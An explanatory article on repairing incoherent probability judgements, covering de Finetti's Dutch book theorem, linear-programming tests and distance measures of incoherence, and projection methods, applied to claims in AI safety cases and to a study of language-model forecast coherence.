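# Repairing incoherent probability judgements: projection methods and their use in safety arguments

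## Coherent probabilities and structured safety cases

Probability judgements about several claims are coherent when a single probability distribution could produce all of them. People and AI systems that judge related claims one at a time can give incoherent probabilities, which projection methods repair by replacing them with the nearest coherent ones. Incoherence matters in practice for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case logically connects many claims to a final claim that guides a decision, such as whether to release an AI model, so incoherent probabilities can affect the decision.

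An assessor might accept that claims A and B together imply claim C, but assign probabilities of 0.95 to A, 0.90 to B and 0.70 to C. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but no probability distribution that respects the implication can assign all three.

The conflict is easiest to see in terms of doubt, meaning one minus the probability. The assessor's doubt is 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B. If C is false, then A or B must be false too, because otherwise C would follow. The probability that C is false therefore cannot exceed the probability that at least one of A and B is false, and that probability is at most the sum of the two doubts:

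P(not C) ≤ P(not A or not B) ≤ 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

In terms of probabilities, the same inequality reads:

P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 = 0.85

The stated probability of 0.70 for C is 0.15 below the lower bound of 0.85. The derivation does not assume that A and B are independent. The probability that at least one of them is false equals the sum of the two doubts only if A and B are never false together, and any overlap raises the lower bound on C. The bound of 0.85 is achievable with a distribution that assigns 0.85 to all three claims being true, 0.10 to only A being true and 0.05 to only B being true.

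The assessor could satisfy the inequality by raising C to 0.85, lowering A to 0.80, lowering B to 0.75, or moving all three a little, so the violation does not show that C is the mistake.

### Worlds, assessments and coherence

The idea of coherence comes from Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician and a founder of the subjective school of probability, which treats a probability as one person's degree of expectation. He assigned probabilities to events, a term he used narrowly. *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) reconstructs an event as a single case that will turn out true or false, where neither party to a bet on it knows the answer yet and both agree in advance on what would settle it. In a safety argument, the claims play the part of events. "The model will fail this test on Friday" qualifies as an event, but "The model is safe"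 does not until somebody specifies what would count as unsafe.

A world is one logically possible combination of truth values for all the claims being assessed. Three claims have eight combinations, but the implication rules out the one in which A and B are true and C is false, so the example has seven worlds. An assessment is the list of probabilities that the assessor states, here (0.95, 0.90, 0.70). In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) call an assessment a "forecast" and define it as coherent when some probability measure gives every claim exactly its stated probability. This means that a total probability of 1 can be divided among the worlds so that each claim's stated probability equals the sum for the worlds in which the claim is true.

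Some incoherent judgements are easy to spot. Predd and colleagues describe a person who assigns a probability of 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a second event that must happen whenever the first does. The incoherence in the running example is harder to spot, because no two of its three probabilities conflict. A and C could have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 if B were less likely, and B and C could have their stated probabilities if A were less likely. A reviewer who checked the claims in pairs would find nothing wrong.

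Coherence is also a weak requirement. An assessor who gave A 0.05, B 0.10 and C 0.70 would be coherent even if the evidence strongly supported A and B. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti never thought coherence was enough, and also expected probabilities to come from rigorous inductive reasoning on all the available information.

### De Finetti's theorem and the Dutch book

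De Finetti connected coherence with betting. Suppose the assessor will buy or sell, at a price equal to each stated probability, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that loses money for the assessor in every world. De Finetti proved that an assessment is coherent exactly when it allows no Dutch book.

In symbols, let the stated probabilities be p₁, …, pₙ, and let an opponent choose stakes s₁, …, sₙ, positive to buy tickets from the assessor and negative to sell them. Write wᵢ for the truth value of claim i in a given world, 1 or 0. The assessor's balance in that world is

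s₁(p₁ − w₁) + … + sₙ(pₙ − wₙ)

and the assessment is coherent if and only if no choice of stakes makes this balance negative in every world.

The proof that a coherent assessment admits no book is short. If some distribution produces the stated numbers, then every ticket, and so any collection of tickets, has an average profit of zero under that distribution. A quantity that averages zero cannot be negative everywhere, so no book exists. The converse, that every incoherent assessment admits a book, follows from the geometry of the coherent set, because a flat boundary always separates an incoherent assessment from the coherent ones, and the slope of that boundary gives the stakes. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Hájek insists that a case for coherence needs both results. If coherent assessors were also open to sure losses, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to be coherent.

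In the running example, the opponent sells the assessor one ticket on A for 0.95 and one on B for 0.90, and buys one ticket on C for 0.70. After these trades the opponent holds 1.85 − 0.70 = 1.15. The ticket payouts then depend on which of A, B and C are true.

| A | B | C | Opponent pays on A and B | Opponent collects on C | Opponent's final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 2 | 1 | 0.15 |
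| true | false | true | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| true | false | false | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| false | true | true | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| false | true | false | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| false | false | true | 0 | 1 | 2.15 |
| false | false | false | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |

The opponent gains at least 0.15 whatever happens, which is the difference between the stated 0.70 and the floor of 0.85. If the assessor had given C a probability of 0.85, the opponent would only have broken even in the three worst worlds. The gain is guaranteed only if the implication is certain. If the excluded eighth combination were possible, with A and B true and C false, the opponent could pay out 2, collect nothing and lose 0.85 overall.

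The set-up also needs three rules, listed by Flaminio and colleagues, that no real betting shop would accept. The assessor must accept every bet at the posted prices, the opponent chooses which side to take, and the sums stay small. The first two rules stop the assessor from adding a margin to the prices or declining bets, either of which would hide the assessor's real beliefs. The sums stay small because the value of money to a person does not grow in proportion to the amount.

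De Finetti's second criterion involves no opponent. For each claim, the assessor incurs a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth value. An assessment fails if some rival assessment would have a lower total penalty in every world. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, define both criteria and report de Finetti's proof that the same forecasts satisfy both. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti came to prefer the penalty criterion because betting is partly a game, and a person who expects one side to be better informed or shrewder has a motive to misstate their probability. The penalty criterion can also be interpreted in terms of accuracy, since an assessment with a lower penalty in every world is closer to the truth in every world.

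### Betting prices and consistency

Most critics of the betting argument attack the step from a stated probability to a price, and Hájek gathers many of their examples. Somebody who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly gamble for it at terrible odds, so the price they accept reveals little about what they believe. A bet can also have side effects that change its value, and some claims could never be verified.

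That last difficulty affects safety arguments. Berkovitz points out that a bet on an unverifiable event never pays out, so nobody loses by being incoherent about it, and he concludes that de Finetti's notion of coherence does not apply to such events. A claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is close to unverifiable, because one attack would refute it but no period without attacks would verify it. A developer who wants to use the test on such a claim should first restate it so that a later observer could judge it true or false.

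Critics also question the threat of a sure loss. The assessor can decline to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes, and the same faulty prices guarantee a profit if the assessor takes the other side of the trades. In the running example, reversing all three trades would earn the assessor at least 0.15 in every world. It is hard to call beliefs irrational merely because they could lose money when they could equally well make money.

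The usual reply, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's work of 1926, is that the lost money only illustrates a fault already present in the assessor's valuations. The example shows this fault without any opponent, because the assessor puts a higher value on a package that can never pay more than the alternative. The first package is a ticket on A and a ticket on B, and the second is a sure payment of 1 and a ticket on C. The second pays at least as much as the first in all seven worlds, but at the assessor's own prices the first is worth 1.85 and the second only 1.70.

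This reply assumes that a package is worth the sum of its parts, which some philosophers deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that incoherence need not involve valuing the same thing in two different ways. For example, someone who does not know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and so is less than certain of it, violates the probability axioms without any obvious double standard.

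A more modest use of the theorem avoids these disputes by treating the stakes only as a certificate that the figures are incoherent. Hájek objects to nearly every other premise of the argument, but he does not question the theorem or its converse, and neither depends on anyone placing a bet. Anyone who works through the seven rows of the table can confirm that no distribution produces 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. That seems to be enough for a safety argument. A developer who presents confidence figures as probabilities has already accepted the rules of probability, and a book against them proves that the figures break those rules, whether or not the assessor is irrational.

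### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases come from older branches of engineering. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which set out a research programme on them in 2024, takes its definition from a British defence standard. Under that definition, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The application and environment matter because an argument that covers a chatbot with no outside access may fail once the same model can run code on the open internet.

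*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical case about cyber misuse. The case's top claim, which the whole argument is meant to establish, is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it. The first is that the system, even without safeguards, would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable, and the second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. A narrower claim further down the tree is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a novel type of attack and take the system offline.

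Three subclaims support the seven-day claim. They concern incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and an emergency protocol for shutting the system down. Even if all three are true, the seven-day claim does not follow, because the developer might lose days between one activity and the next. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a sideclaim, which states when the step from the subclaims to their parent claim is valid. In this case, the sideclaim is that the activities follow one another without delay. With it in place, the parent claim can be deduced from the conjunction of the subclaims.

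The lowest claims in the tree rest on evidence. For the emergency protocol, the evidence is a successful test, and this step also has a sideclaim that the test resembles real conditions. A critic might present evidence that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of doubt a defeater, and an unresolved defeater is a reason to lower the probability assigned to the claim above it.

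Each deductive step has the same form as the running example, with several statements that jointly imply another. The inequality applies directly if the confidence numbers are probabilities that the claims are true, but writers on safety cases sometimes use "confidence" differently. Barrett and colleagues use a confidence of 0 to mean that the argument gives the claim no adequate support. On that reading, a claim and its negation could both have a confidence of 0, which no probability distribution allows. An assessor who wants to test for coherence has to define confidence as the probability that a claim is true before collecting any numbers.

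### Why confidence numbers conflict

Some ways of assigning confidence make conflicting figures unlikely. Barrett and colleagues estimate probabilities only for the lowest claims in the tree. They use a version of the Delphi method, which combines estimates from a panel of experts, but with language models in place of the experts. They then calculate the probabilities of the higher claims from these estimates with a fixed rule. Because the top figure is calculated from the figures below it, it cannot contradict them as long as the rule respects the logic of the argument.

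Probabilities can conflict when somebody also judges a higher claim directly. This is likely in practice, because Barrett and colleagues want outside reviewers to challenge the case and expect executives to make the final decision. Either may have a view of the top claim that is largely independent of the tree. A reviewer who has seen similar systems fail in ways nobody had listed could assign the top claim a probability of 0.70 while finding no fault with any particular subclaim. The direct judgement and the one derived from the subclaims draw on different information, and nothing in the process makes them agree.

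The numbers may also come from different people. Hájek reports the philosopher David Christensen's remark that a husband and wife can hold conflicting valuations, and so be open to a Dutch book as a couple, without either being irrational. The same can happen to a safety team. Suppose a security specialist supplies the 0.95 for A, an operations engineer the 0.90 for B and an outside reviewer the 0.70 for C. The reviewer may privately give A 0.85 and B 0.80, in which case C must be at least 0.65 and 0.70 is coherent. The combined list still fails the test because the colleagues disagree, so any repair of the list is a compromise between them.

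A single careful assessor can also give incoherent probabilities. Seven claims can have up to 128 combinations of truth values, and an assessor filling in a form won't check them all mentally. Assessors are not logically omniscient, and Hájek describes the standard behind the Dutch book argument as an ideal for agents who are.

The conflict can also come from the argument step itself. The running example treats the implication from A and B to C as certain, but in a real safety case it usually holds only if a sideclaim is true. Any doubt about the sideclaim raises the maximum doubt about C to 0.05 + 0.10 plus that doubt. An assessor who gives the sideclaim 0.85 can keep all three original numbers, since 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 equals the 0.30 of doubt about C. The apparent incoherence would then have been a doubt about the reasoning that the form gave the assessor no way to record. It makes sense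 to ask the assessor about the step before changing the numbers, because a repair that treats the implication as certain would erase that doubt.

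## How incoherence is detected and measured

The inequality P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 shows the conflict in the running example, but someone has to identify it first. An argument with many claims can impose many such inequalities, some involving several claims. The general test for coherence needs only the list of possible worlds, which a computer can generate from the argument's logic.

### Testing an assessment with a linear program

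The assessor puts the claims in a fixed order and lists the worlds. Each world becomes a vector, with a 1 for each true claim and a 0 for each false one. In the order A, B, C, the seven worlds of the running example are:

(1,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,1), (0,1,0), (0,0,1), (0,0,0)

Call the worlds' shares of the total probability x₁ to x₇, in the same order. The assessment is coherent exactly when some set of non-negative shares gives every claim its stated probability and adds up to 1, which makes four equations:

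- for A: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0.95
- for B: x₁ + x₄ + x₅ = 0.90
- for C: x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + x₆ = 0.70
- for the total: x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇ = 1

In other words, the assessment has to be a weighted average of the seven vectors. Finding non-negative numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations is a linear program, a standard problem that good software can solve. The software returns either a set of shares or a proof that none exists.

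We can add the equations for A and B, then subtract those for C and the total. On the left, x₁, x₃ and x₅ cancel and every other share has a negative coefficient, so the left side cannot exceed zero. The right side is 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.70 − 1 = 0.15, so no shares can satisfy all four equations.

The multipliers in this proof (plus one for A and B, minus one for C) match the trades in the Dutch book from the previous section, where the opponent sold tickets on A and B and bought one on C. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) proves the Dutch book theorem in a similar way, using Farkas' lemma. The lemma guarantees that if such a system has no non-negative solution, there are multipliers that prove it. Every failed test therefore yields a set of bets that anyone can check by hand.

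### The shape of the coherent set

The test also has a geometric form. If A, B and C had no logical connection, any three numbers between 0 and 1 would be coherent, and together they would fill a unit cube. The implication excludes the world (1,1,0), which is one corner of the cube. The other seven corners enclose a cube with that corner sliced off, along the plane through its three neighbours (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). Writing a, b and c for the three probabilities, the coherent set is the part of the cube where

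a + b − c ≤ 1

The slice removes a sixth of the cube's volume. The stated assessment lies inside the removed piece, because 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.70 = 1.15, which exceeds 1.

For any finite list of claims, the coherent set is a polytope, a solid with flat faces. One can describe it by listing either its corners or its faces, called facets, each of which corresponds to an inequality. The corners are easy to list because they are the possible worlds. Hess and Levine illustrate both descriptions with a weather forecast that gives probabilities for "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". The four possible worlds are the corners of a tetrahedron. One of its four facets corresponds to P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) ≤ 1, and the other three keep P(warm and rainy) from falling below zero or exceeding either P(warm) or P(rainy).

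Facets take more work to find. Every bet whose payout is never negative gives an inequality that coherent assessments must satisfy, but infinitely many such bets exist and most of the inequalities are redundant. Hess and Levine prove that the facets come from those bets for which no other bet of this kind breaks even in all the same worlds and at least one more. In the running example, one such bet pays 1 plus the value of a ticket on C, minus the values of tickets on A and B. It breaks even only in the three worlds that lie on the slicing plane.

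A reviewer can check the coherence of a single deductive step in a safety case by hand. When subclaims jointly imply a parent claim, the implication removes one corner of the cube and adds one facet, regardless of the number of subclaims. That facet requires the doubt about the parent not to exceed the sum of the doubts about the subclaims. A whole argument, in which claims appear in several steps, may have facets that nobody would think to write down, so the linear program is safer there.

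### The cost of checking

The number of worlds can double with each added claim, so thirty claims can produce more than a billion. Computer scientists call the general problem of checking coherence probabilistic satisfiability. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, trace a version of it back to George Boole and note that it is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. Some of the difficulty comes from ordinary logic. If every stated probability is 1, the assessment is coherent only if all the claims can be true together, and checking this is already NP-complete for complicated claims.

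The test is more practical than this suggests. If an assessment of m claims is coherent, some distribution over at most m + 1 worlds produces it, so 31 of the billion worlds are enough to prove that thirty probabilities are coherent. Column generation can often find those worlds without listing the rest. It starts with a handful of worlds and solves the small linear program. If there is no solution, some set of bets makes a sure profit in the worlds listed so far, and the method searches for an unlisted world in which those bets fail to profit. If it finds one, it adds that world to the list and repeats the process. If none exists, the bets profit in every world and are a Dutch book. De Bona and Finger report that such methods can handle large problems, so a safety case with a few dozen claims is probably within reach.

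### Three distances from coherence

A yes-or-no test of coherence does not distinguish small errors from large ones. If A has probability 0.95 and B has probability 0.90, the assessment fails whether C is given 0.84 or 0.10. The usual remedy is to measure the distance from the assessment to the nearest coherent one, which depends on how the changes to individual probabilities are combined.

In the running example, a + b − c is too high by 0.15. Changing one claim by 0.15 would fix this, and so would changing all three by 0.05 each. For each distance, the table gives the smallest possible value and the betting limit under which an opponent's greatest guaranteed profit equals that value.

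| Distance | What it adds up | Running example | Limit on the opponent's bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | total of all the changes | 0.15 | at most one ticket per claim |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.087 | squared stakes total at most 1 |
| Largest gap | the biggest single change | 0.05 | stakes total at most 1 |

A linear program can calculate the largest gap with one extra unknown, ε. Each claim's shares must add up to within ε of its stated probability, and the program makes ε as small as possible. For the L1 distance, the program uses a separate ε for each claim and minimises their total. The L2 distance involves squares, so it needs a quadratic program.

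Squared distances also appear in research on what language models believe. Hess and Levine discuss a method by Burns and colleagues that trains a probe, a simple function of a model's internal state, to estimate the model's probability for a statement and for its negation. The training penalises the squared difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 1, which is twice the squared L2 distance from coherence. Hess and Levine propose extending the penalty to many related statements. They reason that numbers which obey more of the laws of probability are better candidates for beliefs.

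### Why the largest gap equals a betting profit

The match between the largest gap and a betting profit holds for every finite list of claims. De Bona and Finger prove it, crediting the statistician Robert Nau with similar earlier results, and Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give a short proof. Stakes here count tickets, and purchases and sales count equally towards the total. An opponent with stakes s₁, …, sₙ wants the greatest gain that is certain in every world:

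max over stakes, min over worlds, of s₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + sₙ(wₙ − pₙ)

The minimum gain over the worlds at the corners of the coherent set equals the minimum over every coherent assessment q, because an average of the gains in several worlds is never lower than the lowest of them. The gain is linear in the stakes and in q, and both vary over closed, bounded, convex sets, so by the minimax theorem the maximum and the minimum can be swapped.

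After the swap, the opponent chooses stakes against a fixed q. The opponent does best by putting the whole stake on the claim with the largest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ, which gains that gap. Minimising over q then gives the smallest value the largest gap can take, which is the distance in the table. In the running example, the opponent puts a third of a ticket on each claim and guarantees a gain of 0.15 ÷ 3 = 0.05.

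De Bona and Finger prove the corresponding result for the L1 distance, starting from a proposal by the philosopher Julia Staffel in which the opponent may buy, sell or skip exactly one ticket on each claim. They show that for some incoherent assessments, no set of such bets guarantees the opponent a profit, so these assessments would wrongly count as coherent under this measure. Allowing fractions of a ticket fixes this problem, and the greatest guaranteed profit then equals the L1 distance.

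### Choosing a measure

The three distances can rank assessments differently. Suppose a safety case contains two unrelated copies of the running example, with six claims in total. The L1 distance doubles to 0.30 and the L2 distance rises to 0.12, but the largest gap stays at 0.05, because an opponent with a fixed total stake gains nothing from splitting it between two equally profitable books. The largest gap suits a reviewer who wants to know how bad the worst conflict is, while L1 is better for judging how much of the case needs attention.

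Philosophers reached similar measures through betting. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the loss from a Dutch book by the amount at risk, because the raw loss depends on how much the opponent bets. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) compares several versions. The amount at risk on each bet can be the most the assessor could lose, the most the opponent could lose, or the number of tickets, and the figure for the whole set of bets can be the sum or the maximum of these. In the paper's example, an assessor will pay 0.60 for a ticket on an event and 0.60 for a ticket on its opposite, and so loses 0.20 for certain. If the amount at risk is the number of tickets, the rate of loss is 0.10 using the sum and 0.20 using the maximum.

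The choice of measure also matters in the running example. The rate is 0.05 per ticket, which again equals the largest gap. It is 0.07 relative to the 2.15 that the assessor could lose on the three bets taken separately, and 0.18 relative to the 0.85 that the opponent could lose. A reported degree of incoherence therefore means little unless the developer names the measure.

Schervish and colleagues find that counting tickets has better mathematical properties. Suppose an assessor gives a positive probability to an impossible claim. If the loss is measured against the assessor's own money at risk, the rate of loss is 1 whether the stated probability is 0.01 or 0.99, because the assessor loses the full price of the ticket either way. Counting tickets gives rates of 0.01 and 0.99, which seems far more sensible.

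The idea also applies to people who never state a probability. A statistician who always tests at the 5% level, however precise the measurements, makes choices that imply a prior probability for the hypothesis under test. In one example, the implied probability is 0.76 when the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 and 0.67 when it is 2. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, so the two policies together are incoherent, at a rate of up to 0.083 of the statistician's money at risk.

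De Bona and Finger prove that no measure of incoherence can meet three modest requirements at once. The first is that the score is zero for all coherent assessments and only for those. The second is that small changes in the probabilities produce small changes in the score. The third is that a claim doesn't affect the score if it belongs to no minimal conflict, which is an incoherent set of probabilities that becomes coherent if any one of them is dropped.

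De Bona and Finger's proof uses three claims: "X and Y" at slightly over 0.5, "X and not Y" at 0.5, and "X" at 0.8. The first two form the only minimal conflict, because their probabilities add up to more than 1. If the first probability falls to exactly 0.5, these two claims no longer conflict, but together they imply that X is certain, which contradicts the 0.8. A score that ignored the 0.8 until this point would have to jump. De Bona and Finger keep continuity and weaken the requirement that a score ignore claims outside every minimal conflict. In a safety case, fixing each minimal conflict separately may therefore not make the whole list coherent, and a probability outside all of them may still have to change.

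### Whether less incoherence means better judgement

Degrees of incoherence provide a way to compare assessors. De Bona and Staffel defend such comparisons, arguing that credences, or degrees of belief, are more rational the closer they are to coherence. Their case is partly practical, because moving closer to coherence reduces exposure to Dutch books, and partly about accuracy.

Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, accepts the practical argument but objects that these rankings can depend on chance. He imagines two people with opinions about a coin with an unknown chance θ of tails. Each opinion is a curve over the values of θ from 0 to 1, and it is coherent only if the area under the curve is 1. The first person's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite area. The second person's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has an area of π, so the second person is much closer to coherence.

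They toss the coin once, and both update by Bayes' rule, multiplying their curves by θ if it lands tails and by 1 − θ if it lands heads. After tails, the area under Ana's curve is still infinite and the area under Ben's is π/2, so Ben remains closer to coherence. After heads, Ana's curve becomes a flat line at 1, which is coherent, while Ben's area is again π/2. This reverses the ranking, although both followed the same rule and neither controlled the coin. Babic concludes that approximate coherence is a poor standard for comparing how rational two people are.

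The reversal depends on Babic's choice not to rescale the curves. Bayes' rule normally ends by dividing the curve by its area, which would make Ben coherent after either result and equal to Ana in coherence after heads. Babic omits this step because it would erase the incoherence he wants to follow, and because Ana's original curve has infinite area and so cannot be rescaled. But without rescaling, even a coherent flat curve would have an area of 1/2 after one toss and would count as incoherent. An infinite area also has no counterpart in a finite list of probabilities.

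A simpler form of luck does affect safety cases. Suppose a test settles claim A and the assessor updates only A's probability. If A turns out true, its probability rises to 1 and the excess in the running example grows from 0.15 to 0.20. If A turns out false, the conflict disappears, because the implication no longer constrains B and C. Proper Bayesian updating would revise B and C as well, but assessors often update forms one box at a time. The score describes the current list of numbers, so it would be a mistake to use it to grade the person who wrote them.

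### Incoherence in language-model forecasts

In a study published in September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar used the largest-gap measure to test 15 language models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The models forecast stock returns on 100 stock-days, each pairing one stock with one date between August and December 2025. For each stock-day, a model saw the previous 60 daily returns and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges can combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The researchers normally asked about each event in a separate session so that the model could not see its other answers. They collected 365,100 responses across all the experiments.

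For example, in one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either one happening. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the third is 0.0334 too high. An opponent who splits a one-unit stake evenly across the three events is guaranteed a profit of about 0.011.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. The profit reached at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of the profit, because the models gave probabilities to four decimal places. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, so making its answers coherent would on average require moving at least one probability by about 20 percentage points. The running example, at 0.05, falls between the two, although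 the comparison is rough because adding events to a list can raise the measure but never lower it.

Accuracy varied much less, with the models' average Brier scores, which measure squared error, ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but Andrews and Sarkar warn that a coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate. Someone certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150%, for example, would be perfectly coherent.

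Forecasts were less coherent when the events were more closely linked by logic. When GPT-OSS-120B forecast two stocks together, adding questions about joint outcomes raised the guaranteed profit by an average of 0.0024. Part of that increase could come from having more questions, so the researchers also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely they were logically linked. The more closely linked sets still gave higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. Safety cases consist almost entirely of logically linked claims, so this result is a reason to expect incoherent probabilities when a model assesses those claims one at a time.

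Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, written as short notes from the person requesting the forecast, had a larger effect, in some cases raising incoherence about tenfold. Incoherence rose most when the person expressed optimism or offered an admittedly uninformed guess that the probability was around 70%. Notes that mentioned having coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70% also caused a statistically significant increase. Among relevant additions, a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but a company headline made them less so.

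Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. Asking about all 14 events in a single query reduced the incoherence almost to the level of rounding error. These prompt experiments used only that model, and the whole study covers only stock returns, so the effect sizes may not carry over to safety claims.

The method carries over easily because it doesn't need outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar also applied it to forecasts of single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008. A developer could test a model's probabilities for a safety case in the same way, long before anyone knows which claims are true. It would make sense to ask about each claim separately first, even though a single query would probably give more coherent numbers. Separate answers can expose a conflict between the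 probabilities the model gives for the top claim and for the subclaims, which a single query might hide from a reviewer.

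## How projection finds the nearest coherent numbers

A distance from coherence measures how serious a conflict is, but the assessor still needs new numbers to put in the form. Most of the distances in use give exactly one nearest coherent assessment, which can differ from one distance to another.

### The minimisation problem

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the stated probabilities and q₁, …, qₙ a coherent candidate to replace them. A cost function d(q, p) measures how far one claim has moved, and projection solves this problem:

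minimise d(q₁, p₁) + … + d(qₙ, pₙ) over all coherent q

Hess and Levine prove that the problem has exactly one solution if at least one coherent candidate has a finite total cost and the cost function meets three conditions:

- The cost is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.
- The cost is strictly convex in q, so a value halfway between two others costs less than the average of their costs.
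- The cost has no upward jumps, so if a series of values approaches q, the cost of q is no higher than the limit of their costs.

The condition on jumps ensures that a solution exists. Because the coherent set is closed and bounded, we can choose a sequence of candidates whose objective values approach the minimum and which converges to a point in the set. The condition then ensures that this point attains the minimum.

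Convexity rules out a second solution. If two different candidates tied for the smallest distance, the point halfway between them would also be coherent, because the coherent set is convex, and it would be closer than either, which is a contradiction. The set must be convex as well as the distance measure. If assessors could only call a claim true or false, for example, a stated probability of 0.5 would be equally far from both answers.

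Projection leaves a coherent assessment unchanged, because the nearest coherent assessment is the assessment itself. Hess and Levine also show that for smooth, strictly convex cost functions, the repaired numbers change continuously with the stated numbers, as long as the stated numbers lie strictly between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, a small edit to the form cannot make the repaired numbers jump.

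### Squared distance

The simplest measure of distance is the squared change, (q − p)². In the running example, a + b − c is 1.15 and must be at most 1. Going below 1 would only increase the distance, so the reductions in A and B and the increase in C must total exactly 0.15.

Suppose A fell by 0.07, B fell by 0.05 and C rose by 0.03. Moving 0.01 of the adjustment from A to C would keep the total adjustment at 0.15 and reduce the sum of squares, because 0.06² + 0.04² is less than 0.07² + 0.03². Similar shifts reduce the sum further until all three changes are equal. Each probability therefore changes by 0.05, giving A 0.90, B 0.85 and C 0.75.

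Only one distribution over the seven worlds produces these numbers. It gives 0.75 to all three claims being true, 0.15 to only A being true and 0.10 to only B being true. The repaired numbers therefore imply that A and B are never false together and that C is false whenever either of them is. The assessor stated neither implication; both follow because projection stops at the edge of the coherent set, where the probability that C is false reaches its maximum, the sum of the probabilities that A and B are false. An assessor who expects A and B to fail together has a reason to raise the probability of C further.

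### Two logarithmic distances

Squared distance gives the same cost to a move from 0.95 to 0.90 as to a move from 0.55 to 0.50, although the first doubles the doubt and the second barely changes it. The main alternatives come from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single claim, the binary KL divergence is

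f(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This formula comes from the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the real probability is q, then f(q, p) is the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for stating p instead. The same construction works for any proper scoring rule, and for the Brier score it gives squared distance. Predd and colleagues proved that projecting with the resulting distance improves an incoherent forecaster's score in every world.

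Binary KL shifts every claim's log-odds by the same amount, down for A and B and up for C. The log-odds of q is ln(q/(1 − q)), and the slope of f at q is the log-odds of q minus the log-odds of p. At the minimum, the slopes for A, B and C must be equal in size, since otherwise moving some of the adjustment from a claim with a steeper slope to one with a shallower slope would lower the total.

In the running example, the shift that removes the conflict is about 0.42. It divides the odds on A and B by about 1.53 and multiplies the odds on C by the same factor. The odds fall from 19:1 to about 12.5:1 on A and from 9:1 to about 5.9:1 on B, and rise from about 2.3:1 to about 3.6:1 on C. The repaired probabilities are about 0.926, 0.855 and 0.781.

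The KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping its arguments gives a different distance, f(p, q). This is the expected extra penalty for stating the repaired number q if the original number p was right. Its slope in q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), and at the minimum the slopes for the claims are again equal in size. The change in each claim's probability is therefore proportional to q(1 − q), which is largest at 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. The changes are about 0.029 for A, 0.051 for B and 0.070 for C.

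| Distance | Equal for all three claims | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stated numbers) | – | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| Squared | change in probability | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.750 |
| Binary KL | change in log-odds | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.781 |
| Swapped KL | change in probability divided by q(1 − q) | 0.921 | 0.849 | 0.770 |

Both logarithmic distances move C the most, because it is the least certain of the three. The repaired values for C differ by about three percentage points, but the gap can be wider in a larger argument. Suppose ten subclaims, each with a probability of 0.97, jointly imply a parent claim with a stated probability of 0.50. The doubts about the subclaims add up to 0.30, so the doubt about the parent, 0.50, is 0.20 too high. Squared distance splits the 0.20 equally among all eleven claims, so the parent rises only to 0.518. Binary KL raises it to 0.584 and swapped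 KL to 0.575.

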